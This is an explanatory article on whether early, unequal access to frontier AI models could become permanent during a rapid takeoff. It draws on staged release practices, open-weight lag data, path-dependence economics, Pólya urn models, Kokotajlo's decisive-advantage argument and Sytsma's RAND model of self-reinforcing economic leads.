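# Lock-in of early access to frontier AI during a rapid takeoff

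## Early access to frontier AI and the argument that it becomes permanent

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model runs on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training on data. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Everyone else needs permission from someone who has both, so for each new frontier model someone decides who may use it first, for what, and for how long.

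Most models reach the general public within months, so these decisions look temporary, but some writers argue that very fast AI progress would make them permanent. They expect the first people with access to use their months of advantage to get further ahead and to secure things they can keep. The result would be lock-in, a point after which the range of likely long-run outcomes is much smaller. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) contains most of this argument, though it is about power in general and treats access to AI as one part of it.

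### The order in which a model reaches people

A developer's own staff get access to its models first. The updated version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used internally before release. Outsiders can wait months. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Internal use continues after release, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the common definition of internal deployment as exclusive use, and reserves "unreleased" for models that only, or almost only, the developer can access. A company may therefore keep an advantage over its customers even with a model it sells them, if its own staff can run it on more chips or under fewer restrictions.

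Testers and governments usually get access next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for evaluation and early access, as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Governments have their own reasons to want early access. *Cut Off*, a 2026 essay on the politics of AI access, gives the example of an intelligence agency that holds secret software flaws and would like to know which of them a new model can find, so that it can use them before anyone issues a fix.

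Chosen partners get access next. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) calls Anthropic's most capable frontier model to date. OpenAI soon restricted a comparable cybersecurity model in a similar way. These restrictions are meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Paying customers follow, with different kinds of access. Some firms connect the model directly to their own software, while most people use it through a finished product such as a chatbot.

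*Cut Off* forecasts that this staggered release will become the rule. US security agencies would get access first, followed by trusted defenders (mostly American firms), then companies that have passed identity and security checks, and finally everyone else, often through limited products. By the time a model is openly available, its successor would already be going through the same stages.

The last group consists of people who use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They rarely get the frontier model itself, but they get a different model of similar ability some time later. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 lets other organisations host and modify it on their own machines. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay as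 the time between the release of the first public proprietary model to reach a given score on a common index and the release of the weights of an open model with the same score. Several leading open models trailed by roughly two to six months. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Amazon's Ergo was 175, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November 2026, was only 64. The gap looks somewhat wider on cybersecurity tasks, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months.

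Raschka counts the lag from public release and notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer's employees are therefore ahead of open-weight users by the internal period plus the public lag. If a developer kept a model to itself for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and an open equivalent followed four months after release, the employees would have had a ten-month head start.

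Some models may never be released to the public. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether AI labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half of this small sample expected the labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant expected labs to hold back their strongest base models because selling them is uneconomic and invites distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The labs would instead distil the strong models themselves into cheaper ones for sale. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), what a company does with its best model internally determines which models outsiders get later, and when.

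### What an access allocation settles

An access allocation settles who may use a model, from when, how much, for what purposes, and how those terms can change. Some allocations are set out in contracts or government frameworks. A developer's internal use of its own model is also an allocation, and the earliest one, though it is seldom recorded in a document that outsiders can read. Published proposals tend to focus on a few of these terms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for instance, sorts AI into three tiers by purpose and capability, allowing anonymous use in the bottom tier and limiting the top tier to vetted organisations and purposes. Whether early access becomes permanent depends just as much on timing, quantity and how an arrangement ends.

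| What it settles | Internal use | Release to chosen partners | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees, perhaps a few outside experts | Named organisations | Anyone with the hardware |
| From when | Often before any outsider | Before general sale | Once the developer publishes the weights |
| How much | As much as the developer's chips allow | A quota, or what the partner can pay for | What the user's own hardware can run |
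| For what | Anything, including building the next model | Stated purposes, such as fixing security flaws | Nearly anything, since licence terms are hard to enforce |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer, sometimes with a government | The developer, once |
| How it ends | When the developer chooses | By general release, withdrawal or a newer model | It doesn't: the developer cannot recall the weights |

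The row on quantity matters because a government or a start-up can be on the access list and still get too little of the model to do much with it. Each additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips, whereas one more customer for ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing. *Cut Off* therefore describes access as close to zero-sum.

### Rapid takeoff

The argument that early access becomes permanent depends on a rapid takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement so that years of progress fit into months. If AI improved slowly, there would be time to revise the first allocation. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a wider consequence, in which AI speeds up research generally and a century of technological progress happens in a decade.

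MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case on a comparison of growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the research work AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets roughly ten times cheaper each year and developers have about two and a half times as many chips to run it on. AI's growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a trivial share of it, but determines how fast the total grows once AI does about as much research as people do.

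They then ask how much total research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. Their model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns: ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another. With both included, effort would have to rise about 600-fold, close to one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, where the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own software progress, effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Because slow physical experiments and a shortage of laboratory equipment would hold progress back, they also test a much stricter requirement of 10,000-fold, which the projected growth still exceeds. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The weak point is the extrapolation, which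 assumes that AI reaches parity with human researchers and that efficiency keeps improving for years afterwards. They see a roughly even chance that AI research feeds back into ever faster AI progress.

Forecasts of when any of this might happen vary widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described how, within months, he went from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer to expecting AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50%.

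The speed of a takeoff matters to access because institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If people sped up too, only the dates would change. But people would still think at their usual rate, so they would have as little time to respond as if they had lived through the original century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

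Terms of office, treaty negotiations and the replacement of chief executives would last about as long as they do now. If progress were ten times faster, a developer that reviewed its list of partners every six months would review it only once per five years of progress at today's rate, and a four-year presidential term would cover forty years of progress. An arrangement that everybody regarded as provisional could then outlast most of the important events.

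### The argument in five premises

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the relevant claims in separate passages on economic concentration, first-mover advantages and the timing of agreements. Put in order and applied to access, they give this argument:

1. A few actors hold the best AI systems first.
2. Their lead widens itself, because being ahead speeds up the one who is ahead.
3. They convert the lead into assets that last after it ends, such as property, know-how or legal rights.
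4. They shape the rules under which everyone else has to operate.
5. They can resist later attempts to redistribute what they have gained.

Therefore the first allocation of access settles, in large part, the long-run one.

The first premise is partly about newcomers. Famous researchers have raised billions for new laboratories. In 2026 FutureSearch, a forecasting group, looked at six of these laboratories and judged that three were not on course to reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s.

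MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that accelerating growth can widen an early lead. If two countries or companies grow at the same constant percentage rate and one is six months behind, the ratio between them stays fixed. If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio increases, even though the follower is on the same path and still only six months behind. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

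As examples of the third premise, they say a leader could buy mineral deposits or the best sites for power stations before others saw their value, build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where ownership is unclear, or file huge numbers of patents. They offer Russia as a precedent. It increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and the modern state still draws much of its power from that land. The same passage includes the fourth premise, as they warn that a leader could use temporary influence to shape national and international regulation.

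The fifth depends on timing. Today neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead, so both could gain from a binding promise to share, because most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of a vastly richer world to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to promise anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that help from superintelligent AI could go to a few company leaders, people with influence in one country, or nearly everyone, and that if the group is small, the rest of society may find it hard to hold its members to account. They do not regard the outcome as fixed, and they want access to frontier AI to stay open to many parties, within and across countries, with agreements in place before a takeoff begins.

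The argument depends on some premises more than others. If the lead widened without limit, its holders would need to convert little of it, and if they converted it quickly enough, the result would survive the loss of the lead. The fifth premise is necessary either way, since a government that could still tax, regulate or break up the winners could undo the result. The argument also fits some early holders better than others. A developer can use its model to build a better one. A bank or a foreign ministry with early access usually can't, so its lead would have to grow in other ways. A bank, for example, might take customers from rivals still waiting for access.

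### The view that leads erode

Many people who work with AI instead expect any lead to be short and the technology to become abundant soon. Falling prices give this view a good deal of support. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves report that the cost of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in under three years. Copying also helps other developers catch up. *Cut Off* cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models could now do many of the coding and other agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, and that the industry had begun to worry that models would become a commodity.

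Sceptics also question how far AI could improve itself. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that AI, working with a fixed stock of chips and data, could improve itself many times over before the gains ran out. If the gains run out early, followers catch up in the ordinary way, by imitation, independent discovery, purchase or theft.

Defenders of the argument answer that older models become abundant first. *Cut Off* argues that falling costs will make the abilities of Mythos cheap next year but not those of its successor, which a firm or an army needs if its competitor has it. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a model a few months old is good enough for the purposes that decide who ends up with wealth and power. The answer may differ between, say, running a hospital and defending a computer network against an attacker with a newer model.

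## What lock-in means for an access arrangement

Suppose a bank gets a frontier model ten months before its competitors and uses it to win some of their customers. Its lead could last for decades without growing, or grow quickly and still disappear. The claim that early access becomes permanent can therefore mean several things, each needing its own evidence.

- The lead is temporary if it ends more or less when the head start does, because the customers drift back once every bank has the model.
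- It is persistent if it outlasts the head start, perhaps because moving an account is a nuisance and the customers stay.
- It is self-reinforcing if it makes itself larger. The extra income might pay for earlier access to the next model, which wins more customers.
- It has led to lock-in if a well-informed observer, who could not have said so before, can now say with some confidence who will dominate banking decades later.

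A lead can persist without growing, and a self-reinforcing lead stops growing when there are no customers left to win or a regulator steps in. Lock-in can also happen without a single winner, for example if three banks settle into fixed shares of the market.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

The definition of lock-in used here is a short version of one by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). They say a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run form beforehand and much less afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows.

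Lock-in applies to one feature at a time. It may be nearly settled whether the public will ever get the best model while it is still open which company will lead. A locked-in feature can also change over time. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence. Either country's system of government might change beyond recognition, but which country became dominant would still affect how the long run goes.

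The survey *What is lock-in* quotes a simpler definition, also from Finnveden, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Some facts about AI access meet only one of the two definitions. For example, a developer's staff will always run a new model before any outsider can, because they have to build and test it. This meets the simpler definition because it is so stable, but not the longer one, because it was never in doubt and so no decision settled it.

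MacAskill still finds the word "lock-in" awkward and prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning lasting effects that could easily have been absent if history had gone differently. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but many of the cases that worry him involve powerful people who could change things and never do. He also notes that the definition has no sharp boundary, since "notable" and "significantly" are matters of degree. He counts effects as persistent only if they last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. An arrangement that kept most people away from the best AI for thirty years would fall far short of that, though it would matter a great deal to anyone living through it. A claim of lock-in should therefore state how long a feature would last as well as what the feature is.

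### An urn with two colours

The Pólya urn, a standard model from probability theory, makes the differences easier to see. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. The colours could stand for two developers and the balls for research advances, so that a developer with more past advances is more likely to make the next one.

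Before the first draw, every long-run red share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the first draw happens to be red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected long-run red share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. On average, later draws leave it there. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which would raise the share to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 1/2, so the expected share is still 2/3.

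That average covers a wide range of outcomes. After the first red draw, red has a 75% chance of ending up with the majority of the balls, a 19% chance of ending up with more than 90% of them, and a 1% chance of ending up with less than 10%.

Uncertainty about the long-run red share shrinks as the urn fills. If the urn holds 100 balls and 60 are red, the long-run share has a 95% probability of lying between about 50% and 69%. With 6,000 red balls out of 10,000, the range is about 59% to 61%. This is lock-in by the definition above, although both colours keep a share and no single draw caused it.

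The result depends on how much a colour's lead raises its chance of being drawn next. Suppose the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After a first red draw, the next is red with probability 4/5, compared with 2/3 when the chance is proportional to the number itself, and there is a 54% chance that no blue ball is ever added. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) shows more generally that if the chance is proportional to the number of balls raised to any power above 1, one colour eventually gets every further ball.

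At the other extreme, a fair coin decides the colour of each new ball, whatever the urn contains. After a red first draw, the expected red share is 55% when the urn holds ten balls and 50.5% when it holds a hundred, and it keeps falling towards a half. The long-run share is a half whatever the first draw, so there is nothing to lock in.

For powers between 1/2 and 1, Oliveira reports that one colour eventually takes the lead and keeps it forever, but its lead shrinks towards zero as a share of the urn. For powers below 1/2, the lead never stops changing hands, but the first change can take a very long time if the urn starts with many balls and a clear majority of one colour. With a power of 1/4, doubling the number of balls at the start makes the first change take about eight times as long. Someone could watch such a lead last for years and easily mistake it for lock-in.

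Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, points out that the order of past draws from the basic urn makes no difference to what follows. Three reds and then a blue leave the same urn as a blue and then three reds, and the two sequences are equally probable. In this model, a developer that starts late but matches the leader's total is as well placed as the leader. This doesn't hold when a prize goes to whoever comes first, as with a patent.

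Page concedes that balls and urns bear little resemblance to people and institutions. In the urn models, no newcomer adds a third colour, and no theft or tax removes balls. Which rule best fits frontier AI depends on the conditions under which leads grow, such as how easily followers can copy.

### Path dependence in economics

Economists argued about lock-in for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defined a path-dependent sequence of economic changes as one whose eventual outcome depends a good deal on much earlier events, including chance ones. Its example was the QWERTY keyboard. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs were appearing. Touch typing then arrived, adapted by its inventors to QWERTY. Typists learned the layout most offices had, which gave offices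 a reason to buy more QWERTY machines, and by the mid-1890s the industry had settled on it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive.

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a more general form. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if every firm became more efficient as it grew, the market would go to whichever one first got a good start. Any firm could win, and economists had no way to say which would. In the 1980s Arthur treated the growth of such a market as a process subject to random events, where small events sometimes determine the winner. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) lists the features Arthur found in these processes: nobody can predict the outcome at the start, changing course gets harder with time, early accidents don't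 cancel out, and the winner may be worse than an alternative that lost.

Critics concentrated on the last of these. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence by whether anyone made an avoidable mistake, and used the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats as one illustration. To apply these degrees to access, suppose a developer has one pilot place for a medical model and two hospitals want it.

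In first-degree path dependence, the early choice has lasting effects but causes no overall loss. The hospitals are equally good, the developer tosses a coin, and the winner is still ahead twenty years later. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known. The developer picked the hospital that looked better on the evidence, but the other would have made better use of the model. In third-degree path dependence, people failed to take a better option that they knew about and that was feasible. For example, the developer could have admitted both hospitals with little downside, or both would now gain from a different arrangement but nobody organises it.

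Liebowitz and Margolis think that the first two degrees are common and that the third, the only one that implies a market failure, is hard to demonstrate. They argue that people who are losing from a bad arrangement have a reason to look for a better one, and that if the costs of switching exceed the gains, there was no feasible improvement. They also dispute the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which a rival keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days, but Liebowitz and Margolis call the QWERTY case "highly problematic". QWERTY therefore illustrates well how early events can settle a standard, but it is poor evidence that the world got stuck with a bad one.

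In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), David replied that path dependence had never been about inefficiency. He defined a path-dependent process as one that cannot shake free of its own history, whether or not the result is wasteful. An earlier version, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), had called the three degrees "of limited usefulness" for studying history.

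The three degrees are useful for judging access because anyone who calls an allocation a mistake has to name an alternative that was feasible and known at the time. But Liebowitz and Margolis judge an outcome by total wealth, and the worry about early access is largely about who ends up with wealth and power. An arrangement that made the world as rich as it could be but gave nearly all the gains to two companies could pass their test.

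### How a short lead could buy a longer one

Early holders may be able to secure an advantage permanently in stages, though few could do it in one step. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines the leaders of a new world government who are fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use the ten years to make another twenty very likely, and the twenty to develop the means of holding power for forty. The point of no return may then come well before anyone has the technology to entrench power permanently, and it could even be in the past. He suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its constitutional values into AI-run institutions, the men who wrote those values down in the eighteenth century will have shaped the very long run.

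How long a head start lasts depends on how much further advantage each period secures. If a developer starts with a ten-month lead and each period of advantage secures another half as long, the total can never exceed twenty months, but if each secures another twice as long, six periods last more than fifty years. Longer periods also give the developer fewer chances to lose its position. If it has a 10% chance of losing its position in each period, its chance of surviving all six doubling periods is 53%. If it had to win again every ten months at the same odds, its chance of lasting equally long would be about 0.1%.

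Many rulers have tried to achieve lock-in and failed. MacAskill accepts that civilisation has changed constantly, but argues that the causes of that change may not last. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced foreign rivals and disruptive inventions. Advanced AI might remove each of these limits, for instance through institutions run by AI systems with fixed goals. This argument is more convincing for a world government than for a company, because a company is subject to a state and would at some stage have to secure its position against the government as well as its competitors.

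### When the arrangement ends and when the advantage ends

An access allocation and the advantage it gives can end at different times. Early users can keep their gains after a developer opens the model to everyone, and a developer can keep a restricted list for years after being on it has stopped giving any advantage.

| | The advantage fades | The advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The allocation ends | A two-week beta test of a new model, followed by general release | A patent that a firm filed during its head start |
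| The allocation continues | A restricted tier whose model is no better than cheap public ones | A developer's exclusive use of its best model in AI research |

The beta testers get two weeks of practice, which hardly matters a year later. The firm with the patent loses its special access on the same day, but it can still charge competitors for using the invention, possibly for twenty years. An end date on early access therefore limits how much advantage the holders can gain, but it doesn't remove the advantage they already have.

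The restricted tier is the reverse case, because its membership can stay fixed while its members' advantage disappears. Suppose a developer admits fifty vetted organisations to a cybersecurity model and never adds another. If open-weight models keep following the frontier by six or seven months, as Barry found for cybersecurity tasks, outsiders will have something as good within a year. The fifty would keep their advantage only if the developer kept giving them each new model first.

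In the last cell, the arrangement and the advantage reinforce each other. A developer with sole use of its best model for AI research may use it to build a better one, and then keep that one to itself as well. Whether this works depends on how much the model adds to the research, but the first allocation could determine later ones more directly here than in any other cell.

A promise that early access will be temporary covers only the access, not the advantage gained from it. To judge whether that advantage lasts, an outsider would have to look at market shares, property, skills or research output some time after everyone else gets access.

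### Two hard cases

Suppose three developers take turns at the frontier, so no company's lead lasts more than a year, but everybody else remains well behind all three. The holders change, but the inequality stays. Page describes something similar in early Stuart England, where men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat at one time depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each eligible man served about equally often. Women were never eligible, and rotation among the men did not change that.

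By the definition of Finnveden and his co-authors, the identity of the leading developer has not locked in, but the division between the three developers and everyone else may have. Frequent changes of leader are good evidence against the first kind of lock-in and weak evidence against the second. MacAskill makes the related point that the persistence of values matters much more than that of any particular person or regime. If the three developers want the same things from the rest of the world, which of them is ahead matters little to outsiders. Competition among the three would matter to outsiders if it led them to admit newcomers or sell their best models sooner, and then the inequality might not last either.

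In the other case, a holder could share access at any time but never does. For example, a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, and each year its managers decide to wait, although no law or contract prevents a release. This counts as lock-in under a definition based on probability, provided that release has become unlikely enough, but not under one that requires escape to be impossible.

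How likely the developer is to ever share the model depends on whether the yearly chance of sharing holds steady or shrinks. With a steady 20% chance each year, the model will probably be public within about three years. With a steady 2%, that takes about 34 years, but release still comes eventually. Suppose instead that the chance starts at 20% and halves every year, perhaps because the developer's income increasingly depends on being the only one with the model. Then there is about a 65% chance that it never shares the model, even though the first year is the same as in the steady 20% case.

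A holder's stated willingness to share is weak evidence that access will widen. Whether sharing is getting harder is better evidence. Pierson quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who says path dependence means that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". This can happen even when the holder's motives are good. For example, a developer might withhold one model because it would help attackers, then withhold the next for the same reason.

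## When a head start grows and when it fades

A head start of a given length produces a larger lead when the technology improves faster. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a follower on the same path. If capability doubles every year, the developer's model is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every two months, it is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. In general, the ratio of the two models' capabilities is 2^(head start / doubling time).

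Capability has no natural unit, but the evaluation group METR estimates the longest task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so a six-month head start meant a 1.8-fold gap in task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, which makes the same head start a 2.7-fold gap.

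The lag of open-weight models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. With a doubling time of 129 days, a four-month lag is a gap of a little under twofold, and a nine-month lag more than fourfold.

A follower six months behind the leader reaches any given level of capability six months later, whether capability doubles monthly or yearly. With monthly doubling the gap is 64-fold, but it would close in six months if progress at the frontier stopped. A widening gap therefore doesn't create lock-in by itself. For lock-in, either the delay has to grow beyond six months or the leader has to use the six months to secure a lasting advantage.

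### Leads in ideas and leads in months

The worry that a short lead could be decisive owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough for its holder to take control of the whole world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. According to one reader's 2020 summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a machine that became superintelligent months before any other might have such an advantage. Critics replied that progress would be gradual and spread across many projects, so nobody would get far enough ahead.

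In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a decisive strategic advantage is possible even in a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI brought progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead in that era.

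A project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret and using everyone else's public ones, so it would not need to out-invent everyone else combined. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of takeoff.

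Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. A project with 50 secret ideas in a field that produces 100 a year is six months ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 50 ideas put the project only 18 days ahead, and it would need 500 to stay six months ahead.

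Whether a project's lead in months lasts depends on where the speed-up comes from. The review compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars at the same moment, the second car ends up less than three seconds behind. Similarly, if 90% of a leader's new ideas come from public research, its lead in months shrinks quickly when public research speeds up.

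A developer that sells its best model to everyone speeds up its rivals' research as well as its own, unlike one that reserves the model for its own staff. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

Followers may also depend on the leader more than their short delay suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause in AI development. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely.

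Gan assumes a six-month delay and a twelve-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. These figures imply that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the leader also stopped all diffusion, the follower would have to make the same progress at a fifth of its former speed, which would take about 30 months. A short delay could therefore become much longer if companies stopped publishing research and selling their models.

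Diffusion can also hold a gap steady. If the leader moves at a constant speed, the gap settles at the size where diffusion makes up for the follower's slower research. The lead then persists but doesn't grow, so it isn't self-reinforcing.

### Sytsma's model of two blocs

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) examines when a lead would start to reinforce itself. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage, a term adapted from Bostrom, if economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance by its own efforts. The bloc need not be able to conquer anyone.

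The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. Each uses capital, human labour and AI to produce a single good. Sytsma tracks three gaps between them:

- The technology gap is how much more productive the leader's technology is for a given amount of use.
- The deployment gap is how much more widely the leader uses AI across its economy.
- The hardware gap is how much more capacity, such as chips and data centres, the leader has to run AI on.

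The model measures gaps as logarithms of ratios, so they add instead of multiplying. If investment moves quickly and hardware is plentiful, a leader with technology twice as good and deployment twice as wide has four times the income.

Each gap tends to change at a rate that depends on its own size and on the other gaps. Six parameters describe most of this dependence.

| Parameter | What it measures | Values tried (per year) |
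|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much a higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

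If λx is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves about every five years as the follower imitates the leader. A positive λx means the leader's better AI helps it improve AI faster than the follower can, as in an intelligence explosion.

With those parameters, the three equations are:

- Change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- Change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap
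- Change in the hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

One more term pulls the deployment gap back when it exceeds the hardware gap, since a bloc can't use more AI than its chips can run. In that case the technology gap also depends on the hardware gap, because the leader learns only from AI it can run. During the head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months, outside advantages also push all three gaps up. These advantages then fade, leaving only the feedback.

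### The two tipping points

Suppose first that hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, so that the technology gap would shrink if left alone. The leader's lead can still grow, through a loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology widens use. This happens if

βρ > λxλz

The lead grows if the loop between deployment and technology is stronger than the forces that close the gaps. A deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|, and each unit of technology gap can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. The lead therefore grows when the product of these two ratios is greater than 1, which means that βρ is greater than λxλz. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and λx and λz are both −0.2, so βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is 0.04. The lead in this example grows explosively, even though rivals copy the technology fairly quickly.

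When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through investment instead. The leader's extra income pays for chips, the chips let it use more AI, and that experience improves its technology, which raises its income again. The lead grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ appears on both sides because extra hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware. This partly offsets the rate λh at which the hardware gap would otherwise shrink.

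In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, λx and λh are −0.15, β is 0.2 and μ is 0.05. The left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, and the right side is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015. The left side is smaller, so the gap closes. If β were 0.35, the left side would be 0.0175 and the gap would grow.

But crossing the tipping point makes little difference for a long time. With β at 0.2, an income gap would eventually shrink at a rate that takes it from fourfold to twofold in about 32 years. With β at 0.35, the gap would grow from twofold to fourfold in about 72 years. Over a decade or two, an observer would have trouble telling a slowly fading lead from one that is slowly locking in.

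The same example sets ρ at 0.4 and λz at −0.15. If hardware were plentiful, the first condition would apply, and the gap would grow because 0.08 is well above 0.0225. Measured in logarithms, it would double about every five years. In this example, the shortage of chips keeps the leader from pulling away.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Each combination of head-start length and investment speed had 500 runs. "Fast" investment means capital flows immediately to wherever it is most productive, and "slow" means it builds up gradually from savings.

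In about a fifth of Sytsma's simulations, the gap between leader and follower was closing at the end. In the rest it was growing, and Sytsma counted separately the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years to reach that ratio.

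| Head start | Gap closing (fast / slow investment) | 100-fold gap within 20 years (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

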